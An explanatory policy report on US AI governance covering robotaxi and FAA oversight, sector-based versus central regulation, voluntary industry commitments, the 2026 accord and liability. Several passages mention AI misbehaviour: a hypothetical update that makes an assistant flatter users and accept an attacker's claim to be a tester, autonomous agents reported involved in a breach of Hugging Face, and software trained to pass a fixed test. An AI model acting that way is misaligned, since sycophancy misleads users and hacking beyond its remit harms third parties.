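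The reports also depend on companies being honest. In October 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA and later paid a $1.5 million penalty. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the crash, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November.

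Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rates. In 2025 its own researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas and found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries. Claims Journal reported in July 2026 that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, had also found Waymo's cars much safer than human drivers.

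This is strong evidence about injuries on the roads where Waymo operates, but deaths are too rare to compare over 56.7 million miles. About 36,640 people died in US motor vehicle crashes in 2025, or about 1.1 for every 100 million miles driven, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *National Roadway Safety Strategy* (2026). At that rate, average drivers would have caused fewer than one death over the same distance. Waymo's results are also weak evidence about a competitor with different sensors and software.

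### Federal plans and bills in late 2026

The department set out its current approach in an April 2025 framework and expanded it in a national strategy on September 3, 2026. Neither document binds companies. Its work on removing equipment requirements is furthest along. During 2026, NHTSA proposed changes to standards on gear displays, windshield wipers and defrosters, tire labels and brake pedals for vehicles that no human will drive. These vehicles would still have to stop within the same distance. Once NHTSA finishes these and several related rules, companies like Zoox may no longer need exemptions.

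Trucks have a separate regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration. Its rules require placing warning devices around a stopped truck, which is difficult when nobody is on board. In January 2026 the agency gave the driverless truck company Aurora a temporary waiver, and it later sought comments on a five-year exemption.

Standards for how well automated vehicles must drive are further off. In June NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary oversight program proposed at the end of the Biden administration. Industry comments suggested that few companies would join, and safety advocates thought a voluntary program was too weak. The agency is now preparing to ask for public comment on minimum performance standards. It is also providing $5 million over three years for a group of experts to gather data for those standards, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red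 Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, expects the first standards by the end of Trump's term in January 2029, before the group's three years end. Writing them is hard because federal standards need objective, repeatable tests. NHTSA could have a dummy pedestrian step out at a fixed distance, but a company could train its software to pass that test without making it better at handling real pedestrians.

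Congress could set requirements itself, and several House bills would do so:

| Bill | Main provisions on automated vehicles | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act | A documented "safety case" from each manufacturer; crash reporting; removal of manual controls | Passed a subcommittee 12–11 |
| Motor Vehicle Modernization Act | A one-year deadline for decisions on exemptions; regular review of standards | Passed committee 48–1 |
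| BUILD America 250 Act | Federal safety rules for self-driving trucks, with power to override some state rules | Passed committee in May |
| AV Emergency Response Coordination Act | Minimum standards for dealing with emergency crews | Introduced in July |

The votes on the first two come from Congress Docket, an unofficial tracker. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough. The SELF DRIVE Act would require it to cover topics such as school buses, local traffic laws and cybersecurity, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026). The bill would also create a national database of crashes and mileage (PolicySoup, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*), which would fix the main weakness in the current reports. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group,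 objects to the bill's "broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority" in testimony by Brooks (2026).

Eno thought Congress was unlikely to pass a framework for driverless passenger cars this session. The wider transportation bill also appeared unfinished on November 18, when *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reported on a campaign against it.

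### How the FAA approves an aircraft

The FAA's process for approving an airliner starts years before the aircraft carries passengers. The manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which approves the design, and agrees with the FAA on which rules apply and how it will prove compliance. It then supplies analyses and test results, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft. After approving the design, the FAA approves the production system and certifies each aircraft as fit to fly. Significant later changes to the design, including its software, also need approval.

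Companies usually follow DO-178C for aircraft software, an industry standard that the FAA accepts. It requires more evidence when a failure would do more harm. Engineers write down each requirement, link it to the code that carries it out, and link that code to tests. If a system must warn the pilots when the flaps are out above 200 knots, an inspector can find the code that compares the speed with 200 and the tests at 199 and 201. The inspector can also trace any line of code back to the requirement behind it.

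A neural network that finds runways in camera images does not fit this method. Its behavior comes from millions of numbers set during training, and no particular number corresponds to "recognize a wet runway at night". Checking that tests have run every line of code doesn't help much either. A network may use the same few lines of arithmetic for every image, so a test on one image could run nearly all the code but give almost no evidence of how the network will handle the next.

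Testing alone cannot show that a neural network is safe enough for use in aircraft. For airliners, the FAA expects a catastrophic failure condition to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would need more than 100,000 years to fly that long. Simulation can supply many more hours, but they are useful evidence only if it reproduces the conditions that would cause the network to make errors.

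The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which engineers train and then freeze, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. Inspectors can test a fixed version of a frozen network, but a network that changes in flight could come to differ from the approved version, so the FAA would need a way to assure its safety continuously. The roadmap proposes starting with low-risk uses, building on existing safety rules and industry standards, and extending AI to more critical functions as experience grows. It also tells engineers not to describe AI as if it were a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and operate the system. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods and does not approve any.

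### Who bears the risk of learning?

Supporters of NHTSA's approach can cite Waymo. If the agency had required proof of safe driving before any driverless trip, Waymo might never have driven the miles that now support its safety record, because there was no accepted test and there still is none. About 100 people die on US roads each day, so a long delay to a safer technology would also lead to more deaths.

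Critics reply that pedestrians and firefighters, unlike passengers, do not choose to be around robotaxis. San Francisco has complained to Washington after traffic jams on July 4 and malfunctions during a power outage. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a group that campaigns for stricter vehicle rules, wants binding federal requirements. According to Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, the group also sees a contradiction in NHTSA's November proposal to delay a requirement for better automatic emergency braking in new cars from 2029 to 2031. The department is speeding up driverless cars that depend on automatic braking while giving ordinary carmakers longer to install it.

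Approval in advance can also fail. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, and two crashes in the next two years killed 346 people. In both, conventional flight-control software pushed the nose down after faulty readings from a single sensor. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf.

Waymo's record shows that a driverless service can become safer than human drivers without federal approval, but Cruise operated under the same federal system. NHTSA had no test to distinguish the two companies before they removed their human drivers. Requiring mileage data and an independently checked safety case before a company takes that step would give regulators some basis for telling safer services from less safe ones, without making companies wait for approval of every software update.

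## Is regulation sector by sector enough?

Sectoral regulation works fairly well when an agency already supervises the company using AI and the purpose is known, such as a bank scoring loan applicants. It works poorly for general-purpose models because some of their dangers arise before anyone uses them in a regulated field. No federal agency has general authority to make developers address those dangers before release. Most proposals for change would keep the sector agencies and either expand their powers or put separate duties on developers.

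### The case for sector regulators

Michael Kratsios, OSTP's director, defended a "use case sector-specific approach" at a House hearing in January 2026, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026). He said the FDA should keep regulating AI diagnostics and the FAA drones. The idea has support in both parties. The House's bipartisan AI task force, led by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, made a sectoral structure one of the guiding principles of its December 2024 report. At the January hearing, Obernolte described federal tests of AI models as a toolbox for "our sectoral regulators so everyone doesn't have to reinvent the wheel".

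The main argument for regulating AI sector by sector is expertise. Judging a missed tumor takes different knowledge from judging an unexplained loan refusal or a car that brakes late. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, point out that pre-sale tests work best when they resemble a product's actual use, as crash tests do. An agency that knows the field can also fit its rules to the harm.

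A central AI agency would also have to split the oversight of decisions that people and software make together. Suppose a bank's model decides most loan applications and a loan officer decides the close ones. The AI agency would supervise the model and the bank's regulator would supervise the officer, although any unfairness might come from how the model and the officer work together. Brookings' *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation*, a 2023 proposal by the policy researcher Alex Engler, calls the human and algorithmic parts of such decisions "inseparable". Engler expects that parallel systems of regulation would constantly interfere with each other.

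Existing agencies can also act now, under laws that courts and companies already understand. The University of Florida's *Regulating AI systems* (2026) argues that AI differs from earlier automated systems "in degree, but not in kind". The Internal Revenue Service began using computers to choose tax returns for audit in 1962, and the FICO credit score dates from 1989. The comparison is convincing for a new credit model, since the lender's duties stay the same whatever software it uses. It is less convincing for a model that can both explain a mortgage and attack a computer network, because such a model can have abilities its maker did not plan, which a credit score never had.

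Finally, under sector regulation, companies don't have to answer to both an AI regulator and their own industry's regulator. But some duplication remains. Kratsios gave the example of a drone on a farm, which concerns the FAA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Agriculture Department. OSTP tries to bring such agencies together.

### Gaps between agencies

Many laws apply to the company that makes a decision but not to the company that built the software. Engler described two such gaps in 2023. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, could not act directly against a vendor for selling a discriminatory hiring tool. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act did not cover vendors of algorithmic credit scores. If 200 employers used the same biased hiring tool, the EEOC would have to pursue each employer separately, and the vendor could keep selling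 it.

Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, explains such gaps with an argument others had made for creating the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. They argued that bank regulators had little motivation to use their authority to protect borrowers, while the Federal Trade Commission was motivated but lacked enough authority. Tutt expected the same problem with algorithms, because each safety agency would control only a small share of them.

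Defenders of the sectoral approach can answer that Congress could close a gap without creating a new agency, for example through a short amendment extending the credit law to scoring vendors. Guha and colleagues also advise legislators to ask first whether a harm is specific to AI, since changing some other law may address it better. This answer is good in principle, but Congress has to act each time. The credit union regulator still could not examine technology vendors ten years after GAO raised the idea.

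### Different rules for the same system

Tutt notes that the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly a drone, so two agencies could regulate it differently. Different rules would often be appropriate, because a car that loses track of its surroundings can usually stop, while an aircraft has to keep flying. A rule that suited one would be too strict or too lax for the other.

Other differences have little to do with risk. Zoox gets closer federal supervision than Waymo only because its vehicle has no steering wheel. Developers need regulators' agreement before significantly retraining an AI model used in medicine, but not one used in self-driving cars.

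Agencies can also fail to learn from one another. Brookings' *The case for a federal robotics commission*, a 2014 paper by the law professor Ryan Calo, argued that drones rarely came up in discussions of driverless cars, though both raised safety and privacy questions. Legislators made avoidable mistakes too. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars, the first in the country, defined them so broadly that it would have covered ordinary cars with automatic crash avoidance, and the state had to repeal it and start again. A shared technical adviser could help prevent such errors without making every rule the same.

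### Staff and access

When Toyota drivers reported that their cars had accelerated by themselves, NHTSA lacked the expertise to tell whether software was the cause. It asked NASA, whose engineers cleared the software in February 2011. Calo pointed out that NASA could not keep doing this as cars became more complex.

The shortage has probably worsened in some places. At the January 2026 hearing, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who once worked at OSTP, said that NIST had fired more than 400 employees and that NSF had lost over a third of its staff. Kratsios replied that more than 35,000 people had expressed interest in Tech Force, a program that brings technologists into government temporarily. But these people have not yet been through hiring, and they may not go to the agencies that need them.

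Besides skilled staff, agencies need access to the algorithms they investigate. According to Engler, many cannot require companies to keep an algorithm's data, code and documentation or to hand them over. A regulator might learn that a tenant-screening program had treated an applicant unfairly but find that the vendor had deleted the version used.

A central agency would not increase the supply of engineers. Guha and colleagues warn that it might draw them away from existing agencies and would lack deep knowledge of fields such as finance and medicine. Tutt, by contrast, thought that one agency could pool talent better than ten. A technical center that lends its staff and tests to sector regulators would provide much of that benefit. This is roughly what Obernolte wants from CAISI. However, CAISI depends on developers' consent, so it can offer other agencies expertise but no legal right of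 access.

### One assistant, four requests

Sectoral regulation depends on knowing what a product is for. Developers train general-purpose models on broad patterns in text, images or other data. Researchers call these models "taskless" because they have no single intended use.

Suppose a company sells one AI assistant to the public, and four people use it. One asks whether they can afford a $15,000 loan, another describes chest pain, and a third wants to replace a car's brake pads. The fourth asks for code to break into a hospital's network.

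| Request | Before release | After something goes wrong | What no federal agency covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | No review | The FTC can act against the developer for misleading claims. The CFPB might, since its law covers some financial advice. If a lender uses the assistant to refuse credit, regulators can act against the lender. | Whether ordinary advice is sound |
| Chest pain | FDA review, if the developer intends the product to diagnose or treat disease | The FDA can act against the developer of an unauthorized device, and the FTC against misleading claims. | Mistakes by a product sold for general use |
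| Brake pads | No review | NHTSA can act against the carmaker if the assistant is part of the car. Otherwise, probably only the FTC can act, and only over misleading claims. | Mistakes in ordinary repair advice |
| Network attack | CAISI can test the model if the developer agrees. | The Justice Department can prosecute the attacker. | A duty on the developer to find and limit the danger |

People who are harmed might also sue the developer, and states have their own laws. The first three gaps may be tolerable, since much the same is true of a bad book on car repair. The fourth is more serious because a single success could shut down a hospital.

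CAISI could report the danger to the developer but could not require a fix. Export controls like those on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable limit foreign access to a model but do not replace a domestic safety standard.

Divided responsibility can also hide a common cause, as the four requests show. Suppose an update makes the assistant too quick to agree with its users. It tells the borrower that the payments look manageable, the patient that the pain is probably a strained muscle, and the car owner that the brakes don't need testing. It also accepts the attacker's claim to be a security tester. If the CFPB, the FDA and NHTSA each receive five complaints, none has much reason to investigate, and none can see that the same update caused all 15. The developer might notice, but no general federal rule requires it to tell anyone.

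Kratsios thinks officials pay too much attention to "a small handful of frontier models", because most industries will use smaller models adapted to specific jobs. Sectoral regulation fits those smaller models well. A model that a hospital has adapted for triage has a purpose, a known group of patients and a regulator. But someone attacking the hospital can use the general model without adapting it.

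A better defense of the sectoral approach is that it can protect the targets of attacks. A hospital that repairs its network is safer from every attacker, with or without AI. Guha and colleagues make a similar argument about biological weapons, suggesting that inspecting laboratories that make DNA to order might do more good than restricting language models. After a widely reported study found that chatbots could help students plan a pandemic, Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers by browsing Wikipedia. That comparison involved chatbots from 2023, so it is weak evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026.

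Protecting targets is worthwhile in any case, but the country has thousands of hospitals and only a few frontier developers. Safeguards in the model could protect hospitals that have not yet repaired their networks. They would help much less if the developer had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because users could then remove the safeguards.

### A central agency

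Calo proposed a federal robotics commission, a small group of engineers and legal experts who would advise other agencies, legislators and courts. It would have no enforcement powers at first, because Calo thought general enforcement would be a mistake so early in the technology's life. Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* doubted that such a body would remain advisory, given the history of past agencies. Calo's paper gives that doubt some support by describing the commission as "the kernel of an agency" that could eventually regulate. CAISI already does part of the advisory work for AI. A commission could help the CFPB, the FDA and NHTSA understand the faulty update, but it could not make the developer fix it.

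Tutt wanted an agency that would have to approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms before companies could sell them. Companies would have to show that each algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use. A driving algorithm, for example, might have to match the safety per mile of a typical 2012 vehicle, and the agency could approve it for highways only. Other agencies could keep their roles, but the new one would have the final say on algorithmic safety.

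This would fill the gap before release, but the assistant has no single intended use to test. A good test result on loans would show little about how it handles chest pain. The agency would also have to decide which updates needed a new license. Guha and colleagues add that licensing could protect large companies, which can best afford to comply. AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* warns of "check-box certification" and of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. An approval process that tested only for a few severe dangers, such as hacking ability, would be more practical because testers would know what to look for.

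Tutt also wanted the agency to be independent of politics, modeled on the CFPB. Since the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably cannot protect the leaders of such an agency from dismissal. A central agency would make AI policy more consistent across industries, but a single appointment could change that policy for all of them.

### Stronger sector agencies

Engler would leave regulation with the existing agencies and give them two common powers. With the first, an agency could issue subpoenas for an algorithm's data, code and documentation if the algorithm significantly affected something it already regulated. With the second, it could write binding rules for a category of algorithms after showing that the category:

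- could harm people's access to health care, economic opportunity or essential services;
- affected a large number of people, perhaps 500,000, or more than a quarter of a particular group, such as one occupation;
- influenced decisions that the agency already regulated.

The EEOC could demand records from the vendors of software that screens job applications, as well as from the employers that use it. If it found a problem, it could require accuracy tests, checks for discrimination, or a way for applicants to ask for a human review. Supervising a few vendors would be easier than supervising thousands of employers. The size threshold would give a small company time to develop a new kind of product before the rules applied.

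Engler acknowledges that under his plan, agencies would act only after a category of algorithms had spread, and that they would still need more staff. A 2009 GAO review of 16 federal rules found that they took four years on average, and Trump's ten-for-one repeal order would probably slow rulemaking further. The plan also would not address the attack on the hospital, because it covers decisions about jobs, credit, health care and similar matters.

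### A horizontal law

The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI into tiers and bans a few, such as some kinds of social scoring. For high-risk uses, which include credit scoring and many medical devices, it requires risk management, testing, records and human oversight. Chatbot providers must make clear to users that they are talking to AI, and the Act adds no duties for most other uses. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and those with the most powerful models must assess and reduce severe risks, including the risk that their models help people carry out large-scale hacking.

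The duties under this law depend on the use, financial supervisors generally enforce the rules for banks, and cars and aircraft are mostly left to existing vehicle and aviation rules. Kratsios called the law a "one-size-fits-all" mistake that leads to less innovation, but "one-size-fits-all" is inaccurate. In the example, the law's main advantage is that the assistant's developer has to deal with severe hacking risks even if no bank, hospital or carmaker uses the product.

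The concern about cost and complexity is stronger. While the EU was still negotiating the law, NAIAC (2023) noted that people disagreed about which uses were high-risk. The duties for high-risk uses were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards needed were not ready. It is unclear whether the new dates are final.

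The duties for general-purpose models, which address the main American gap, began on schedule in August 2025. The Commission sought to delay the part of the law that overlaps most with the work of sector regulators. Congress could copy the general-purpose duties without the delayed part. A narrow duty on frontier developers to test for severe dangers, report the results and reduce the risks would leave loans to bank regulators and medical devices to the FDA. Congress would still have to decide which models to cover and who would check the developers' work.

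### How rules can miss their aims

Guha and colleagues describe two ways in which AI regulation can fail even if companies obey it. One is a mismatch between the rule and the harm. A ban on publishing powerful models would not prevent an attack if the attacker could do just as well with ordinary software. The other is a conflict between goals. Except in mortgage lending, Regulation B generally stops lenders from asking about an applicant's race. This protects applicants from misuse of the information but makes it harder to test a credit model for racial bias. A law that simply demanded both privacy and fairness would not resolve that conflict.

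They oppose an AI superagency and recommend starting with better information. Companies would report serious failures, as they already do in fields such as medicine and aviation. Independent auditors, supervised by a body like the one that oversees company accountants, would check companies' claims about their systems. With a shared reporting system, an official could have traced the 15 complaints to one update. Reporting alone would not stop the first failures, but it would cost less than licensing and make any later rule easier to design.

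### Evidence and values

Better evidence could settle part of the dispute. Researchers can measure how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities by comparing people who use it with people who have only a search engine. Incident reports could show how many serious failures fall outside every agency's authority. If very few do, the case for a broad new law is weak. Subpoenas could show whether agencies have missed discrimination because they could not see the records. In a few years, researchers may be able to compare the same companies' products and incidents in Europe and the United States, although other differences between the two will make the results hard to interpret.

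Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a legal working paper, advises legislators to decide why they want to regulate AI before deciding how. One of its examples is algorithmic pricing, in which a company uses AI to charge customers different prices for the same product. A legislator who cares most about privacy might limit the personal data the company collects. One who thinks unequal prices are unfair might ban the practice even if every customer agreed to share that data.

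Legislators also have to decide how much risk patients should bear so that others can get a useful product sooner, and how much accuracy a lender should give up for more equal results. Guha and colleagues point out that if Congress passes only broad principles, companies and agencies will make these choices instead. The same happens when Congress leaves AI to the sector agencies. For example, the CFPB made such a choice in April 2026 when it removed disparate impact liability from Regulation B.

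## Does market-led governance work?

Market-led governance works best when customers can recognize a bad product and the people it harms can sue. It works poorly for the severe dangers of frontier models, because developers hold most of the information and much of the harm falls on people who aren't their customers. AI companies kept many of the promises they made to the White House in 2023, but no one was responsible for checking whether they did. Light regulation explains less of the US lead over Europe in AI than its supporters claim.

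### The case for waiting

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues for "permissionless innovation". As the institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarizes it, companies should be free to experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and targeted laws should deal with specific abuses. If a criminal clones someone's voice to steal from a relative, prosecutors can charge fraud without a law on voice cloning.

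The case for market-led governance rests partly on uncertainty about how a technology will develop. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner points out that no legislator or regulator 30 years ago expected the internet to support so many small online businesses. Strict early rules might have prevented some of these businesses from starting, and few people would have noticed their absence.

Early rules can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. Thierer, in *Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, quotes the warning that "paperwork favors the powerful". A yearly audit costing $1 million would take a fifth of a start-up's $5 million budget but a negligible share of Google's.

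The Trump administration puts more weight on competition with China. On the day he signed the accord with AI companies in September 2026, Trump called AI a race with no "second place" and promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

Advocates of this approach expect lawsuits and reputation to restrain companies. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," Trump said (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). There is some evidence for this view. The day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, although no federal law required it to.

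### What markets miss

Customers have little reason to pay for the safety of third parties, such as a hospital that an attacker targets with a chatbot's help. The hospital isn't a customer, so it can't put pressure on the developer by canceling a subscription. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that the American people bear the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. Pascal wants both regulation and strong legal liability.

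Outsiders also know too little to punish carelessness. In 2026 OpenAI's autonomous agents were involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that The New York Times, relying on internal emails, later reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months earlier. Customers and investors did not know about those concerns at the time, so they could not have reacted to them.

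Competition can lead even careful companies to cut safety testing. Suppose two developers share a $10 billion market, and each could spend two months on extra safety tests. If both test, or neither does, each earns $5 billion. If only one tests, its rival releases first and earns $7 billion, leaving it $3 billion. Each developer earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, so both skip them and still earn only $5 billion each. A law requiring both to test would cost them little more than the tests themselves.

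The China argument matters because the law would not bind a Chinese competitor. Its weight depends on the size of the US lead and the length of the delay. After two months of testing, the US would still be ahead if its lead were six months, but not if it were one. Trump's own statement that the US is "leading by a lot" weakens the case against a short delay.

Critics also worry that companies have too much influence over policy. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry's power, has argued that companies use the idea of a race with China to resist regulation. In an interview with Project Syndicate, Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, blamed corporate lobbying and political dysfunction for the lack of US reform.

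AI companies sometimes use their influence to ask for rules. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed its own federal framework for frontier AI in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which says that democratic processes should decide how society governs the technology and counts the companies' voluntary commitments among the building blocks. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the proposal came out a day after a White House order on frontier models, in the week that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Developers have knowledge that legislators need, but they are likely to suggest rules they can easily meet.

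Voluntary arrangements can favor large companies too. In August 2026 the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clarify how it would treat frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. With a published regulation, a start-up can at least comment on the draft and read the final text.

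In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said it was developing too slowly.

### Did companies keep their 2023 promises?

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangers before release, protect model weights from theft, help people recognize AI-generated content and report publicly on what their models could and could not do.

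In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each item. The average score was about half. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, the six members of an industry safety group called the Frontier Model Forum, each scored at least 60 percent.

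The worst results were for protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, so they may understate what companies did. A company could guard its weights well and say little about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. A high score also does not show that the pledge changed anything, since OpenAI and Anthropic were already testing models for dangers before July 2023. Scoring is harder because, as Wang and colleagues found, the pledge's wording was often too vague to tell what a company had to do.

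Wang and colleagues' main criticism is that the White House collected the companies' 2023 pledges but created no way to monitor them or tell the public about progress. More than two years later, it was still highly uncertain from public information what many companies had done. They found that the White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse avoided some of these mistakes. It is unclear whether anyone has scored the 2023 pledges again since their study.

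Voluntary promises have some value, because the leading developers could show that they had met most of theirs. But companies differed so much that an official could not safely assume a company had kept its promises just because it had signed them.

### The September 2026 accord

The White House tried again on September 29, 2026, with a one-page document. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while other accounts call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

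Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the accord and circulated the draft, according to news reports that Stan cites. The idea came from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president. Trump signed it with the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the executives agreed to the text, but neither company signed.

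Each company promised four layers of protection:

- **Controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) and tries to keep them from hacking other systems.
- **Internal monitoring.** A team inside the company checks the controls and has enough authority to act.
- **External audit.** An independent auditor assesses whether the controls work.
- **Board oversight.** A committee of the board reviews the reports from both groups.

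NPR notes that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised it before. Unlike in 2023, each promise now involves someone who can check the work. This is an improvement, but the companies choose and pay the auditors, and the accord has no penalties.

The first deadlines, at the end of December, are mostly for setting up these arrangements. Each company is also to announce a timetable for technical controls by then. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies promised only to "aim" to hold a meeting for the board review in January. The parties have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

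An audit is only useful if the auditor has something definite to check. A company whose control says that staff will "review" dangerous behavior could pass by holding a monthly meeting. An auditor could learn much more from a control that requires staff to investigate every attempted break-in within 24 hours. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai's company sells this kind of assessment and could profit from stricter rules for auditors, but the question is a good one. Unlike company accounting, the accord has no legal penalties for false reports and no supervisory board to inspect the auditors.

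Reactions to the accord were mixed. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions open. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told NPR that it tries to balance regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was skeptical of putting so much faith in self-policing after the recent hacking incidents.

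### Does light regulation explain the US lead over Europe?

Supporters of market-led governance often cite Europe as a warning. In 2020 European companies accounted for less than 4 percent of the market value of the world's 70 largest online platforms, and US companies for 73 percent. According to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*, Vice President JD Vance told European leaders in 2025 that their rules had made them "late to the race" in AI.

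Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, accepts that the gap is large but denies that technology regulation is the main cause. Bradford gives four other explanations:

- **Markets.** A US start-up can sell to the whole country from the beginning. A European one faces different languages, cultures and national laws, even where the EU has common rules.
- **Capital.** US start-ups rely on venture investors, who accept many failures in return for a few large successes. European start-ups depend more on bank loans, and banks avoid that kind of risk.
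- **Bankruptcy.** US law makes it easier for a founder to fail and start again, while European laws tend to favor creditors.
- **Immigration.** The US has attracted more skilled people from abroad, and Europe has no unified visa system for them.

In a later essay, Bradford also mentions Europe's less flexible labor markets.

Critics reply that regulation has done measurable damage. ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025), from a Washington technology think tank, reports that venture investment in European technology companies fell by 26 percent relative to the United States after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. EPICENTER's *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), from a network of free-market think tanks, finds that 40 of the 147 "unicorns" (start-ups worth at least $1 billion) founded in the EU had moved abroad, mostly to the US.

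The investment figure is a serious objection, because small companies can least afford compliance. But it cannot explain how the gap began, because Amazon, Google and Facebook were already giants before 2018, and ITIF itself describes the earlier investment gap as substantial. A boom in US investment for other reasons would also make Europe look worse by comparison.

The relocations are weaker evidence. The GDPR applies to companies outside the EU if they sell to people in the EU, so a start-up that moves to California but keeps its European customers still has to comply. The move does bring it closer to US investors, which fits Bradford's explanation better.

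US law may have helped American platforms earlier. Section 230, in force since 1996, gave them more protection from lawsuits than European platforms had. Bradford concedes that some rules can impede innovation, but argues that rules can also encourage it. For example, Apple responded to the GDPR by letting users stop apps from tracking them. Apple gained an advantage in advertising because it kept access to data that other companies lost. This supports Bradford's point that rules can encourage innovation, but also Thierer's that they can help the powerful.

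The timing of AI regulation supports Bradford's argument. US companies led in large language models well before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. China has required public chatbots to go through a government security assessment since 2023, and its companies still produce strong models. Neither fact shows that safety rules cost nothing. Most of the evidence from Europe concerns privacy, competition and online content, so it can't be used to estimate how much a testing requirement for a few frontier developers would cost.

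### Can lawsuits replace rules?

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, even if no rule requires it to. Suppose a developer could spend $1 million on tests that would remove a 2 percent chance of an accident costing other people $100 million. The tests would prevent $2 million in expected harm, so a company that expected to pay in full would run them.

Two common problems can change that decision. The first is that proof is often hard with AI, because a victim may not know which model an attacker used. If victims could prove their case only a quarter of the time, the company's expected cost would fall to $500,000, and it would save money by skipping the tests. The second is that a company worth $5 billion cannot pay for a $100 billion disaster. If the chance of such a disaster were 1 in 1,000, the expected harm would be $100 million, but the company could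 expect to lose only $5 million. It would have no financial reason to buy a $20 million safeguard that would be well worth it to everyone else.

Lawsuits have one big advantage over voluntary promises because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents. Duball describes a proposed class action against OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face breach. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI violated a state computer crime law and argue that the agents' autonomy is no excuse. If the plaintiffs win, other developers will have a stronger reason to restrict their agents.

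Companies are paying attention to legal risk. Anthropic told potential investors that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots. Such warnings also protect a company from suits by its own investors, so they are weak evidence that it has become more careful. Legal uncertainty can deter useful products as well as dangerous ones.

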